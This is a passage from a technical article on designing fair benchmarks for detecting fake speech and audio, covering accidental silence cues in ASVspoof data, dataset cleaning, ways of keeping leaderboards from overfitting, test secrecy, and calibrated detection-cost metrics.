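| Vocoded copies of genuine speech | 3.45% | 2.69% | 17.59% | 13.93% |

The detector trained on vocoded copies did slightly better without the silence. Trimming evidently doesn't make recordings harder for every detector, which makes it more likely that the version trained on official attacks had learnt to rely on silence. That version looks about sixteen times better than the other on the ordinary 2019 test, but its EER is nearly three times as high on the trimmed test.

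### A detector that measures only silence

The organisers of the 2021 edition also built a detector that ignores voices altogether. It splits a recording into short frames, marks each one as speech or non-speech, and calculates

score = number of non-speech frames ÷ number of all frames

A four-second recording with one second of silence scores 0.25, and a higher score counts as evidence that the recording is genuine. The detector needs no training. The organisers ran it on uncompressed recordings from the deepfake test, some from the 2019 edition and others from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges, which are competitions for makers of voice conversion programs.

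| Recordings that should score high | Recordings that should score low | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 genuine speech | Voice Conversion Challenge fakes | 9.19% |
| 2019 genuine speech | 2019 fakes | 24.98% |
| 2019 genuine speech | 2018 challenge genuine speech | 11.90% |
| 2018 challenge genuine speech | All fakes | 44.17% |
| 2020 challenge genuine speech | All fakes | 51.14% |

The 24.98% error rate means that, at the right threshold, the share of silence alone correctly identifies about three-quarters of the genuine recordings and three-quarters of the fakes in the 2019 material. That is poor for a detector, but guessing would get only half right, so silence was a useful cue to which 2019 recordings were fake.

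When the fakes come from the Voice Conversion Challenges, the same measurement has an error rate of 9.19%, correctly sorting about ten in eleven recordings. Voice conversion keeps the silences of its source recordings, and these had less silence than the 2019 ones. The third row shows that the detector separates 2019 genuine speech from 2018 genuine speech almost as well, which confirms that the difference has little to do with fakery. The detector is mostly recognising which collection a recording came from. A detector that had learnt to associate long silences with genuine speech would catch most of these fakes but also reject many genuine speakers from the same source, which probably partly explains the poor results on the 2021 deepfake test.

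The choice of measurement also affects how strong a cue appears. The network trained by Müller and colleagues had an EER of 15.12% on 2019 recordings, well below the 24.98% for the share of non-speech. The network used only the silence before the speech, whereas the share of non-speech also counts pauses between words, which were much less informative. A trained network can also learn more complicated patterns than "more silence means genuine". One weak result from a one-feature detector is therefore not enough to show that a dataset is free of accidental cues.

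### How ASVspoof 5 cleaned its recordings

By the fifth edition, the organisers had listed five features that might give attacks away by accident: peak volume, the length of silence at the start, the length of silence at the end, total length and average energy. Wang and colleagues compared these features in genuine and spoofed recordings and found that each attack differed in its own way. The programs behind A17 and A25 scaled every recording to the same peak volume. A21 tended to leave short silences at both ends. A25, a voice conversion program, kept the length of its source recording, while A17 and A21, both text-to-speech programs, set the length themselves.

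The organisers then processed genuine and spoofed recordings in the same way:

1. They scaled each recording so that its highest peak was 1.0.

2. They marked where the speech began and ended, using the speech recogniser Whisper for the test set and a simpler energy-based program for the development set. They then chose a random point in the opening silence and deleted everything before it. The chance of choosing sample n was

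   Pr(n) = exp(−|xₙ|) ÷ the sum of exp(−|xᵢ|) over all samples in that silence

   where xₙ is the height of the sound wave at that sample. The formula favours quiet points, but only slightly. A sample at 0.01 is about 9% likelier to be chosen than one at 0.1, so the cut falls almost anywhere in the silence. They cut the closing silence in the same way.

3. They drew a random length between 4 and 10 seconds and kept one continuous piece of that length. Since the original genuine recordings were 10 to 20 seconds long, this usually removed what was left of at least one end. It also varied the peaks again, because the loudest instant was sometimes outside the piece they kept.

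4. They removed irrelevant metadata, such as audiobook titles.

They did not adjust the average energy, because it already matched after the other steps. To check the result, they compared the five features again and used each one alone as a detector. The distributions for genuine and spoofed recordings were now almost identical.

The organisers cleaned the development and test sets but not the training set, to encourage teams to find methods that learn the relevant evidence even when misleading cues are present. This is realistic, since a company that collects its own training data will rarely get it clean. A team whose detector relies on silence will also see it do badly on the clean development set before submitting it. If the organisers had cleaned only the training set, detectors could not have learnt these shortcuts from it, but nobody would have found out which methods resist them.

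The drawback is that a high EER on the ASVspoof 5 test could now mean either that the detector failed on unfamiliar attacks or that it learnt a shortcut that the test lacks. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of silence clearly separate genuine from spoofed recordings in the 2019 training and test sets, but hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test set. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 training data made the imbalance in training worse. Organisers could distinguish the two causes by publishing a cleaned copy of the training set alongside the original and training the same detector on each.

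Rubio and colleagues also added four seconds of silence or noise to the spoofed recordings in the 2019 test. They used an error score that is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for one that gives every recording the same answer. Adding noise at the start raised the score from 0.004 to about 0.27 for a detector trained on 2019 data, and from 0.006 to about 0.12 for one trained on both editions. They conclude that more training data does not fix the problem if the added data has the same bias.

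That conclusion may be too strong. The detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so four seconds of noise at the start may have left them with almost no speech to analyse. Noise at the end avoids this problem, and it raised the cost to about 0.18 for the detector trained on 2019 data but only to about 0.02 for the one trained on both editions, so the extra data seems to have helped considerably. A third detector, whose training included random trimming of silence along with other alterations, was less sensitive to added noise, but its cost was already 0.20 on the unaltered test.

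### When silence is fair evidence

Deleting all silence stops detectors from using its length, but it may also delete legitimate evidence. As Müller and colleagues point out, recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a text-to-speech program may imitate badly. A detector that uses these flaws is relying on evidence of how the fake was made, whereas the length of the silence mostly reflects how somebody prepared the recordings.

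The organisers accept that the content of a silence can be a legitimate cue but its length cannot, and the 2021 replay task gives some support for this distinction. Playing a recording aloud does not change how long its silences are, so length should have been useless as a cue. Yet the two statistical baselines did worse on recordings without silence, where their EERs rose from 30.02% and 32.16% to 36.65% and 39.09%. They may have been using the sound of the room during the pauses.

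A legitimate cue may still be easy to defeat. An attacker can trim the silence from a fake or paste in background noise from a real recording, as the program behind A26 in ASVspoof 5 does. A bank would be unwise to rely on evidence that a fraudster can delete with free editing software. It is probably best for a benchmark to keep some silence, make its length similar in real and fake recordings, and report separately how detectors perform without it.

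Two edited copies of the test would show whether a detector relies on the length of the silences or their content, which trimming cannot show. In the first copy, the organiser would make the silences the same length without changing their sound. In the second, the organiser would keep the original lengths but fill the silences in genuine and spoofed recordings with the same background noise. If a detector gets worse on only one copy, it was relying on the property changed in that copy. The organiser would need to blend the replacement noise carefully, since an audible join could become a new cue.

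### Auditing a benchmark before release

An organiser can look for shortcut cues before any entrant has the data.

1. **List candidate cues.** Trace how genuine and attack material reached the dataset and note every step that differs, such as the recording equipment, the editing, the file format or a volume setting. Then inspect a sample by hand, which is how Chettri and colleagues found the clicks and tones. For a jailbreak set, the list should include telltale wording that appears in the attacks and never in the harmless requests.

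2. **Compare distributions.** Measure each candidate in both classes and plot the results separately for every attack, because a cue that gives away one program completely can disappear in an average over twenty. Rubio and colleagues compared eleven features between genuine and spoofed speech as a whole, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For the length of the opening silence they also compared each attack separately, and found that its strength as a cue varied widely and that it was enough to give several attacks away. Repeat the comparison between sources of genuine material, since the non-speech detector mostly separated one collection from another.

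3. **Run one-feature detectors.** Calculate the EER from each feature alone, then train a small model on the same feature. The model is necessary because a simple threshold can miss an obvious cue. If genuine peaks are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0 and every fake peaks at 0.7, a threshold does no better than guessing, but a model can learn to look for 0.7. A further model should use all the candidates together, since several weak cues can add up to a strong one. Shuffling the labels and repeating the test gives an idea of how far from 50% an EER can fall by chance.

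4. **Build an altered subset.** Choose recordings at random from both classes and remove or equalise the suspected cue in the same way in each. Mix them into the test without telling entrants. Include a second set with an edit that should not matter, as the removal of pauses between words turned out not to in 2021, so that damage from the editing itself is visible.

5. **Report both scores.** Publish each detector's result on the original and altered versions of the same recordings. If the cue is plainly accidental, like peak volume, the ranking should use the altered version. If it may be legitimate, like the sound of a silence, both scores belong in the main results table, so that a buyer who expects attackers to trim their recordings can choose a detector by the second.

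## Controlling training data, submissions and secrecy

A benchmark with well-chosen held-out attacks and clean recordings can still give inflated scores if information about the test reaches the defenders. There are four main ways this happens:

- **Shared training data.** The developers of large speech models collect recordings from the same public sources as benchmark organisers, so a detector built on such a model may already have learnt from the test speakers.
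- **Repeated scoring.** Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a team that submits often enough can fit its detector to them.
- **Published answers.** The telephone task of 2021 reused the 13 attacks and 67 speakers of the 2019 test, which was already public. The organisers made new recordings and forbade teams to train on the old ones.
- **Attack makers who also build defences.** Someone who wrote a test attack knows what traces it leaves and can make any number of examples to train on.

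### The three subsets of 2021

Teams in the 2021 edition downloaded the test recordings without the answers, ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded one score for each recording. The organisers had divided each task's recordings into three subsets.

| Subset | Feedback to teams | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Results on an anonymous leaderboard, for up to three submissions a day | Faulty submissions, and repeated scoring on the recordings that decide the ranking |
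| Evaluation | One result, from a single final submission | Choosing the best of many results, and tuning to the conditions in the progress subset |
| Hidden | None during the challenge | Preparing for a particular check |

The *ASVspoof 2021* evaluation plan scheduled about seven weeks between the release of the test recordings and the close of scoring, so a team could have made at most about 140 submissions per task.

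The organisers kept some conditions out of the progress subset. They withheld three of the seven transmission conditions in the telephone task, and the best playback device and some rooms in the replay task. In the deepfake task, the progress subset contained only 2019 material, while the evaluation subset added speech from two Voice Conversion Challenges.

This last choice had a large effect. The results paper, *ASVspoof 2021*, reports that 23 of the 33 deepfake detectors had an equal error rate (EER) below 10% on the progress subset, with the best below 1%, but all of them were above 15% on the evaluation subset. The leaderboard had not revealed this weakness. The winning entry's results suggest that the new sources of speech caused it, rather than repeated submissions. Its EER was 15.63% on the whole evaluation subset but only 0.33% on the part that came from 2019 material, with all types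 of compression included. If the team had merely fitted its detector to the progress answers, it should have done badly on those recordings too.

The hidden subsets, which tested detectors on recordings without silence, worked because the teams didn't know about them. An organiser can surprise teams with a particular check only once, since later entrants will have read about it.

Because teams had the whole test set on their computers, the organisers also needed rules about how to use it. Teams had to score each recording independently, without adapting their detectors to the test recordings or adjusting scores by comparing recordings. A team that broke these rules might find, for example, that thousands of recordings shared an odd trait and probably came from one program, but a bank judging a single call could not make that comparison. The organisers could not watch teams at work, so they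 relied on compulsory descriptions of each system and the threat of exclusion.

### Closed and open conditions

Before ASVspoof 5, teams could train only on speech that the organisers specified. By 2024 this rule excluded the most effective detectors, which build on pre-trained speech models. The organisers therefore ran both tasks (spoofing detection alone, and speaker verification that also resists spoofing) under two sets of rules.

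In the closed condition, teams could train only on the challenge's training set and use the development set only for validation. The one exception was that teams in the verification task could also train on VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrity speech. In the open condition, teams could use outside data and pre-trained models, provided they shared no speakers or recordings with the test set or its source material.

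In the closed condition, every team has the same speech to learn from, so a better result is evidence of a better design. But closed results understate what a deployed system could do, because a bank would have no reason to do without pre-trained models and extra data. Team T45 won the verification task in both conditions. Wang and colleagues used an error score that counts rejected customers, accepted impostors and accepted spoofs, where 0 is perfect. T45 scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one. Both entries combined the same type of speaker-recognition network with twelve spoofing detectors, so most of the improvement probably came from the pre-trained model and the extra data behind those detectors.

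Open results are a better guide to what is possible, but they make it hard to tell whether the winner had a better idea or just a larger pre-trained model. The choice of condition can also reverse a conclusion about attacks, as it did for MaryTTS. Running both conditions is worth the trouble. An organiser could also add a third that requires every team to use the same pre-trained model. This would remove the largest source of unfairness and still allow the kind of detectors that people would deploy.

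### When a pre-trained model has met the test speakers

The open rule against shared speakers is hard to apply because the ASVspoof 5 recordings come from LibriVox audiobooks, as do several collections that developers use to train speech models. Many popular models were trained on LibriSpeech, so Wang and colleagues removed every LibriSpeech speaker from the test, which left teams free to use those models. They kept the test speakers who also appear in Libri-Light, and instead barred models trained on that collection. Removing speakers shrinks the test, while barring models makes it less realistic because real defenders can use them.

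Pre-trained models usually learn from unlabelled recordings, so an overlap between their training data and the test set would not directly reveal which test recordings are fake. But a model may process genuine recordings it was trained on slightly differently from new ones, and every fake of the same speaker is new to it. A detector could then learn to treat familiar recordings as genuine, a shortcut that would be useless for a caller whose voice was never in the model's training data.

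An attack's training data can also overlap with the test. The text-to-speech program behind A17 was trained on several public datasets, which included 2,400 recordings of 12 speakers who are also in the ASVspoof 5 test. The test uses other recordings of these people, who make up less than 2% of its speakers. A17 could have imitated them unusually well and so looked more dangerous than it is. To check, Wang and colleagues compared how well A17's fakes of these speakers and of the others deceived a speaker verification system. Better imitation should raise the EER, but it was 42.51% for the speakers in the training data and 44.65% for the others, so the overlap gave A17 no visible advantage.

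This check measures only how closely the fakes resemble their victims. Spoofing detectors rely on other cues, so fakes of the 12 familiar speakers might still be easier or harder to detect. Running the two baseline detectors on the same two groups would show a large difference, but 12 speakers are too few to reveal a small one. The same comparison would be useful for open entries. If a detector does much better on speakers from its pre-trained model's data than on other speakers, the organiser should rank it by its results on the other speakers.

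### Why the best of many scores is too good

Suppose a test has 10,000 recordings, half of them fake, and a team labels each one by tossing a coin, which gives a true accuracy of 50%. If the team submits 1,000 sets of answers, the best will typically score about 51.6% by luck alone. Although the organiser scored it correctly, that figure overstates how well the method would do on new recordings, because it is the highest of 1,000 chance results.

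If a team fixes all its submissions before seeing any scores, this inflation stays small. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k submissions and n test recordings:

probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 recordings and a 5% risk of exceeding the margin, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one submission and 2.3 points for 1,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions.

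The bound fails once a team uses earlier scores to design later submissions. The coin-tossing team can reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that nearly all 1,000 sets are slightly better than chance on this test. If it then submits the majority answer for each recording, it will get about 60% right, although it would still get 50% on new recordings. The team has recovered part of the answer key without learning anything about fake speech. Honest teams do a milder version of this whenever they keep the changes that raise their score and drop the rest.

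### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, is a leaderboard that ignores small improvements. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example five percentage points.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the test.
3. If this is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new figure, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
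4. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old figure again.

The coin-tossing team would see 50% after each of its 1,000 submissions. It could not tell which sets had been lucky, so it would not know which ones to reverse.

An error rate can fall by five points at most about 20 times, so the team can learn very little however often it submits. Blum and Hardt turn this argument into a bound on the difference between the published figure and the true error rate of the team's best submission so far:

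probability that the difference exceeds ε + η ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1)

The next table applies both bounds and the coin-tossing trick to a test of 10,000 recordings. The margins again allow a 5% risk, and the Ladder has a step of five points.

| Submissions | Margin if the team fixes them in advance | Inflation from coin tossing on an ordinary leaderboard | Guaranteed margin with the Ladder |
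|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10.0 points | 16.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points | 17.3 points |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. On the Ladder, the possible error hardly grows, but it is large from the start because it has to cover every strategy a team might try. Actual errors are likely to be much smaller. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate and the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also replayed the submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The two leaderboards did not differ significantly in that test, and the ordinary one showed little overfitting.

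A challenge with a limit like the one in 2021 would probably gain more from a single final submission on separate recordings than from the Ladder, which is more useful for a benchmark that stays open for years. The Ladder's guarantee requires a large test, since halving the error takes about eight times as many recordings. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced this to between five and six times with a randomised version. The guarantee also assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The 2021 organisers asked each team to make one access request per task and approved the requests by hand.

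Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a different method, the reusable holdout. The analyst has a training set and can consult a separate holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added.

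The number of permitted questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of failed comparisons grows no faster than the square of that size. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions grows only linearly with naive reuse. An organiser cannot work out from these growth rates alone how many submissions a particular test can support.

Thresholdout is a poor fit for a benchmark with held-out attacks. It treats a difference between training and holdout results as a sign of overfitting, but in ASVspoof 5 the two differ for nearly every detector because the holdout attacks are not in the training data, so almost every submission would count as a failed comparison. The Ladder avoids this because it doesn't use training results.

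Both guarantees cover a detector's performance on more recordings drawn in the same way as the test, with the same attacks in the same proportions, but not its performance on new attacks. Even a perfectly accurate leaderboard for the 2021 deepfake progress subset would have shown error rates below 10% for the same 23 detectors, all of which then failed on new sources of speech.

The bounds also assume that recordings are independent, which is optimistic when thousands of them come from one program. Because the EER is not a simple average over recordings, organisers who use these bounds should apply them separately to false acceptances and false rejections, at a threshold fixed beforehand.

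### Secret attacks and sequestered tests

An organiser can keep the attacks secret as well as the answers, or disclose them. ESDD 2026, a challenge in detecting fake environmental sounds such as gunshots and fire alarms, tried both. For the first track, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (*ESDD 2026*, 2025) named the three held-out generators in advance and forbade teams to train on them. A team that broke this rule would have been hard to catch. One of the three, a version of AudioLDM 2 that works from a sound clip, was also less new than it looked, because the training set already included the same program working from text.

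A further weakness of the first track was that its progress phase used a random half of the final test, 2,000 of the 4,000 clips. Teams could therefore tune their detectors on half of the material that decided the ranking, whereas ASVspoof had kept its progress and evaluation recordings separate. Each team could also submit three results in the final phase, so its best result could owe a little to luck.

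In the second track, the organisers kept the generation methods secret until the end of the challenge, so nobody could prepare for a named generator. They said only that the fakes were generated from neither text nor a sound clip, and they supplied a small sample of such material, 1% of the development data. It is hard to say how much this secrecy achieved. The AASIST baseline had a test EER of 15.02% in the first track and 15.40% in the second, but its developers had not tried to prepare it for particular generators in either track, and secrecy makes a difference only against teams that would otherwise have done so.

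The WildSpoof challenge separates participants instead. It has one track for speech synthesis and another for speaker verification that resists spoofing. Under the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), nobody may enter both. This rule is most valuable when the synthesis entries are used as attacks in the detection test, which the plan does not promise. Any benchmark that collects attacks from volunteers could adopt the rule, but it may lose some contributors because experts in making fake speech are often also experts in detecting it.

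FVC-onGoing, an online successor to a series of fingerprint recognition contests held from 2000 to 2006, restricts access to its test data the most. Developers submit their algorithms, and the platform runs them on sequestered fingerprints, which the organisers never release. Developers therefore cannot inspect the fingerprints, label them by hand or train on them. They can still learn from their scores, and because the contest never closes, they have unlimited time to do so. An ongoing sequestered test therefore needs a limit on submissions or something like the Ladder even more than an annual challenge does.

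Jailbreaks are harder to keep secret, because many language models run only on their developers' computers. The organiser has to send the attacks there, and the developer can record them. Each jailbreak therefore stays secret only until its first use, unless the developer agrees to delete the records or lets the organiser run the model elsewhere.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outside researchers found the accidental cues in the 2017 and 2019 data because they could examine the recordings. If those tests had been kept secret, detectors might have kept earning high scores from the same flaws for years. A buyer who cannot see any of the attacks also cannot judge whether they resemble the ones a bank would face.

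The ASVspoof 5 organisers released the recordings, the answers and descriptions of all 32 attacks, but they share the protocols for generating attacks and access to the stand-in detectors only on request. This restriction makes misuse a little harder without stopping anyone from auditing the test.

For most benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to keep the answers and exact attacks secret during the competition and release them when a new edition is ready to replace them. Before the competition starts, a few outside researchers who will not enter it should get full access, with permission to publish any flaws after it ends. Such auditors are even more important for a test that stays secret permanently. Its organisers should also publish sample attacks and the results of detectors that use only one feature, so that outsiders can check for accidental cues without seeing the whole test.

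## Scoring a defence so that its weaknesses show

The equal error rate (EER) makes a detector look better than it would be in use, because the organisers set the detector's threshold using the correct answers. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the difference with a public detector trained on the 2019 training set. Its EER on recordings from the 2019 test was 0.21%. They kept the threshold that gave that result and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians.

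Most of the genuine new clips scored below the old threshold, so the detector rejected 78.7% of them while accepting only 0.3% of the fakes. It still scored most genuine clips higher than most fakes, so its EER on the new clips was 11.2%, which alone would suggest a weakened but usable detector.

The EER cannot reveal this kind of shift. Zhou and Wang prove that it stays the same under any change that keeps the scores in the same order. If a detector's scores all drop by five points, a threshold five points lower accepts the same recordings, so the EER is unchanged. But a bank that kept its old threshold would turn away many more customers.

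### Putting a price on each error

The EER also treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which they rarely are. For spoofing detection, ASVspoof 5 therefore replaced it as the main measure with a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The weight β depends on how much each error costs and how common spoofs are. Wang and colleagues assumed that rejecting a genuine recording costs 1, that accepting a spoof costs 10, and that 5% of recordings are spoofs. The average cost per recording is then

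0.95 × 1 × false rejection rate + 0.05 × 10 × false acceptance rate

Dividing by 0.5 gives the false acceptance rate a weight of 1 and the false rejection rate a weight of β = 1.90. The false rejection rate gets nearly twice the weight because genuine recordings are 19 times as common as spoofs, which more than offsets the fact that accepting one spoof costs ten times as much as rejecting one customer.

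A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a detector with a cost above 1 is worse than none. On the In-the-Wild clips, Zhou and Wang's detector would have had a cost of about 1.50 (1.9 × 0.787 + 0.003) at its old threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of spoofs. With the same two costs, β is 19.9 if 0.5% of recordings are spoofs and 0.1 if half are. Organisers should publish both error rates alongside the cost, so that a buyer who expects a different share of spoofs can recalculate it.

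### Minimum cost and actual cost

The minimum DCF is the lowest DCF a detector could have had at any threshold. Finding it requires the correct answers, so it has the same flaw as the EER, but it does account for how serious each type of error is. ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by minimum DCF. In its open condition, entries T51 and T46 had almost equal minimum DCFs of 0.2236 and 0.2245, but their EERs were 7.72% and 9.36%.

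The actual cost is the DCF at a threshold fixed before the test. The organisers derived this threshold by treating each score as a log-likelihood ratio, the difference between log p(X | genuine) and log p(X | spoof). Accepting a recording is the cheaper choice when

β × p(X | genuine) > p(X | spoof)

which means accepting it when its score is above −log(β), or −0.64. The threshold is below zero because genuine recordings are so much more common. It accepts even a recording that is somewhat likelier to come from a spoof, provided that it is less than 1.9 times as likely.

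This works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores can be read as log-likelihood ratios. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate genuine recordings from spoofs. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, points out that a detector can be good at one and bad at the other. The difference between the actual and minimum costs is the extra cost due to poor calibration at the chosen threshold.

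A third measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), assesses the scores without tying them to one threshold:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) over genuine recordings + average of log₂(1 + eˢ) over spoofs]

where s is a recording's score. A detector that gives every recording a score of 0 has a Cllr of 1. Confident mistakes are expensive. A genuine recording with a score of −10 adds about 14.4 to the total behind its average, while one with a score of +10 adds almost nothing.

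### T45 and T27

Team T45 had the lowest minimum cost in the open condition for spoofing detection, and T27 came third.

| | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.59% | 3.42% |
| Minimum cost | 0.0750 | 0.0937 |
| Actual cost | 1.0000 | 0.1375 |
| Cllr | 0.7923 | 0.1927 |

T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so every recording scored above the preset threshold of −0.64 and was accepted. The false rejection rate was 0, the false acceptance rate was 100%, and the actual cost was 1.9 × 0 + 1 = 1. T45 could not have had a good Cllr either, because even a perfect detector that gave every genuine recording a 1 and every spoof a 0 would have a Cllr of 0.73. The problem was common, since 13 of the other 33 entries in the open condition also had an actual cost of exactly 1.

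Wang and colleagues largely repaired T45 with one formula, the logit, which turns a probability y into log(y ÷ (1 − y)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, a score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and the preset threshold of −0.64 corresponds to an original score of about 0.34. The conversion greatly reduced T45's cost over a range of thresholds, but left its minimum cost and EER unchanged because the scores stayed in the same order.

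The logit alone will not calibrate every detector. A network's probabilities reflect the mix of genuine and spoofed recordings it was trained on, and the ASVspoof 5 training set has almost nine spoofs for every genuine recording. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, corrects for this mix when it converts probabilities. T45's developers had weighted the two classes differently in training to offset the imbalance (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge*). That may be why the plain logit worked so well.

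T27's developers calibrated their scores before submitting them. *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024) describes how they set aside about three-quarters of the development recordings and used logistic regression to find the best way to rescale and shift the scores. T27's actual cost was still 47% above its minimum cost, but it was the lowest actual cost of any open entry.

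T45's actual cost of 1 makes it look worse than it was. The rules encouraged calibrated scores but didn't require them, the ranking ignored calibration, and anyone deploying T45 could have applied the logit to its scores with one line of code. Improving discrimination, by contrast, usually requires a better detector. Organisers should report both costs because a high actual cost alone could come from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

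### Whether a threshold survives new conditions

Zhang and colleagues calibrated a detector on the ASVspoof 5 development attacks. This lowered its actual cost from 0.121 to 0.047 on those attacks and from 0.417 to 0.224 on the test attacks. The gap between 0.047 and 0.224 might suggest that much of the calibration was lost on new attacks.

Most of the extra cost on the test probably came from poorer discrimination rather than a poorly chosen threshold. At the EER threshold both error rates equal the EER, so the cost is 2.9 times the EER. With a test EER of 8.083%, that comes to 0.234. The actual cost was 0.224, so the preset threshold did slightly better than the EER threshold.

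In that experiment the threshold still worked on new attacks from the same challenge, whereas Zhou and Wang's threshold failed on speech from a new source. The two experiments used different detectors, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to set the threshold using one source of genuine speech and test it on another.

Correcting the threshold without labelled recordings is risky. Zhou and Wang recalibrated a detector by assuming that the top quarter of scores were genuine and the bottom quarter fake. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of clips are genuine, this reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a sample of the 2021 deepfake test, where 96% of recordings are fake, the same method made the detector accept everything. A more thorough fit avoided this failure but was no better than leaving the threshold alone. A bank would not know what share of its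 own recordings were fake, so it could not tell whether the assumption was safe.

### Results for each attack

A single cost for the whole test can still hide a serious weakness. Chen et al. and Stourbe et al. published a minimum cost for each of the 16 test attacks. The table shows the costs for five of these attacks and three ways of summarising all 16.

| | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| A18, text-to-speech with an adversarial filter | 0.0502 | 0.0328 |
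| A19, MaryTTS | 0.0593 | 0.1622 |
| A24, voice conversion | 0.0080 | 0.0968 |
| A27, voice conversion with an adversarial filter | 0.0949 | 0.0608 |
| A28, YourTTS | 0.2218 | 0.3332 |
| Average of the 16 attacks | 0.0564 | 0.0721 |
| Average of the nine underlying programs | 0.0636 | 0.0929 |
| All recordings together | 0.0750 | 0.0937 |

T27 had the lower cost on nine of the 16 attacks, including six of the seven with adversarial filters. T45 was ahead overall because it did much better on A19, A24 and A28. A buyer worried mainly about adversarial filters would have reason to prefer T27. Wang and colleagues found that the top three entries in the closed condition also changed order between attacks, for example between A18 and A21.

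These figures are still too favourable, because each one uses the best threshold for that attack, and a detector in use has only one threshold for all attacks. At the threshold that gives its EER of 2.59%, T45 rejects 2.59% of genuine recordings, which adds 1.9 × 0.0259, or 0.049, to the cost. The cost on A28 is at least 0.222 at every threshold, so at this threshold T45 must accept at least 0.222 − 0.049, or about 17%, of the A28 recordings, which are made with YourTTS.

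Even the result for one attack can average over very different conditions. T27's cost on A28 was 0.081 for uncompressed recordings and 0.706 for recordings compressed with Opus at telephone bandwidth, and a bank that takes phone calls needs the second figure. Stourbe and colleagues suggest that such compression removes high-frequency evidence.

The choice of measure can also change which attack looks worst. T45's closed entry had its highest EER on MaryTTS (31.80%, against 28.99% for YourTTS). When errors are weighted as ASVspoof 5 specifies, YourTTS was the worst attack, with a minimum detection cost of 0.838 against 0.626 for MaryTTS.

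### Ranking by the worst attack

Attackers can choose their method, which is an argument for judging a defence by its worst result. In 2019 this would have changed the ranking completely. Among entries that used a single detector, the leader had a cost of 0.156 over all attacks but 0.991 on A17, the attack that defeated most of the leading entries that year. One of the organisers' simple baselines had an overall cost of 0.261 but only 0.657 on A17, which made it better on its worst attack than all five leading single detectors, as Nautsch and colleagues reported. (The 2019 costs also include errors by the speaker verification system, so they are not comparable with those from ASVspoof 5.)

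However, the worst result alone is a poor basis for a ranking. It depends on one attack, which may be unusual, and adding attacks to a test can never improve it. A detector with a worst cost of 0.3 across 30 attack families may well be safer than one with a worst cost of 0.2 across five. Ranking by the average over families, and publishing the worst family beside it, would be more stable and would give each mechanism the same weight however many variants the organisers had collected.

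That weighting makes a difference in ASVspoof 5. Four of the 16 test attacks derive from one text-to-speech program, ToucanTTS, and three from another, ZMM-TTS. Grouping the attacks by underlying program leaves nine groups. These only approximate families, since an adversarial filter might count as a separate family and MaryTTS is closely related to one of the other programs.

### Half a million recordings, 16 attacks

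If the 542,086 spoofed recordings in the ASVspoof 5 test were independent, a false acceptance rate of 2.59% would be accurate to within about 0.04 percentage points. That margin is roughly right for predicting how T45 would do on more recordings from the same 16 attacks, though slightly too narrow because many recordings share a speaker. It is almost no help in predicting how T45 would do on a seventeenth attack, since T45's equal error rate on the existing ones ranged from 0.28% to 9.62%.

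For new attacks, the number that matters is the number of families. Suppose that a share p of all future families would defeat a defence, and that the n families in the test are independent random draws from them. The chance that none of the n defeats the defence is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean result would be an unlikely piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of only 5%:

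(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 16 families, p = 1 − 0.829, or about 17%, so a defence that stopped all 16 could still fail against about one future family in six. If one family succeeds in the test, the same method gives a bound by setting the probability of at most one success to 5%.

| Families in the test | Upper bound if none succeeds | Upper bound if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
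| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 9 | 28% | 43% |
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

The organiser has to decide in advance what counts as success, for example more than 10% of a family's spoofs getting past the preset threshold. More recordings make it clearer whether a family succeeded, but they do not lower these bounds.

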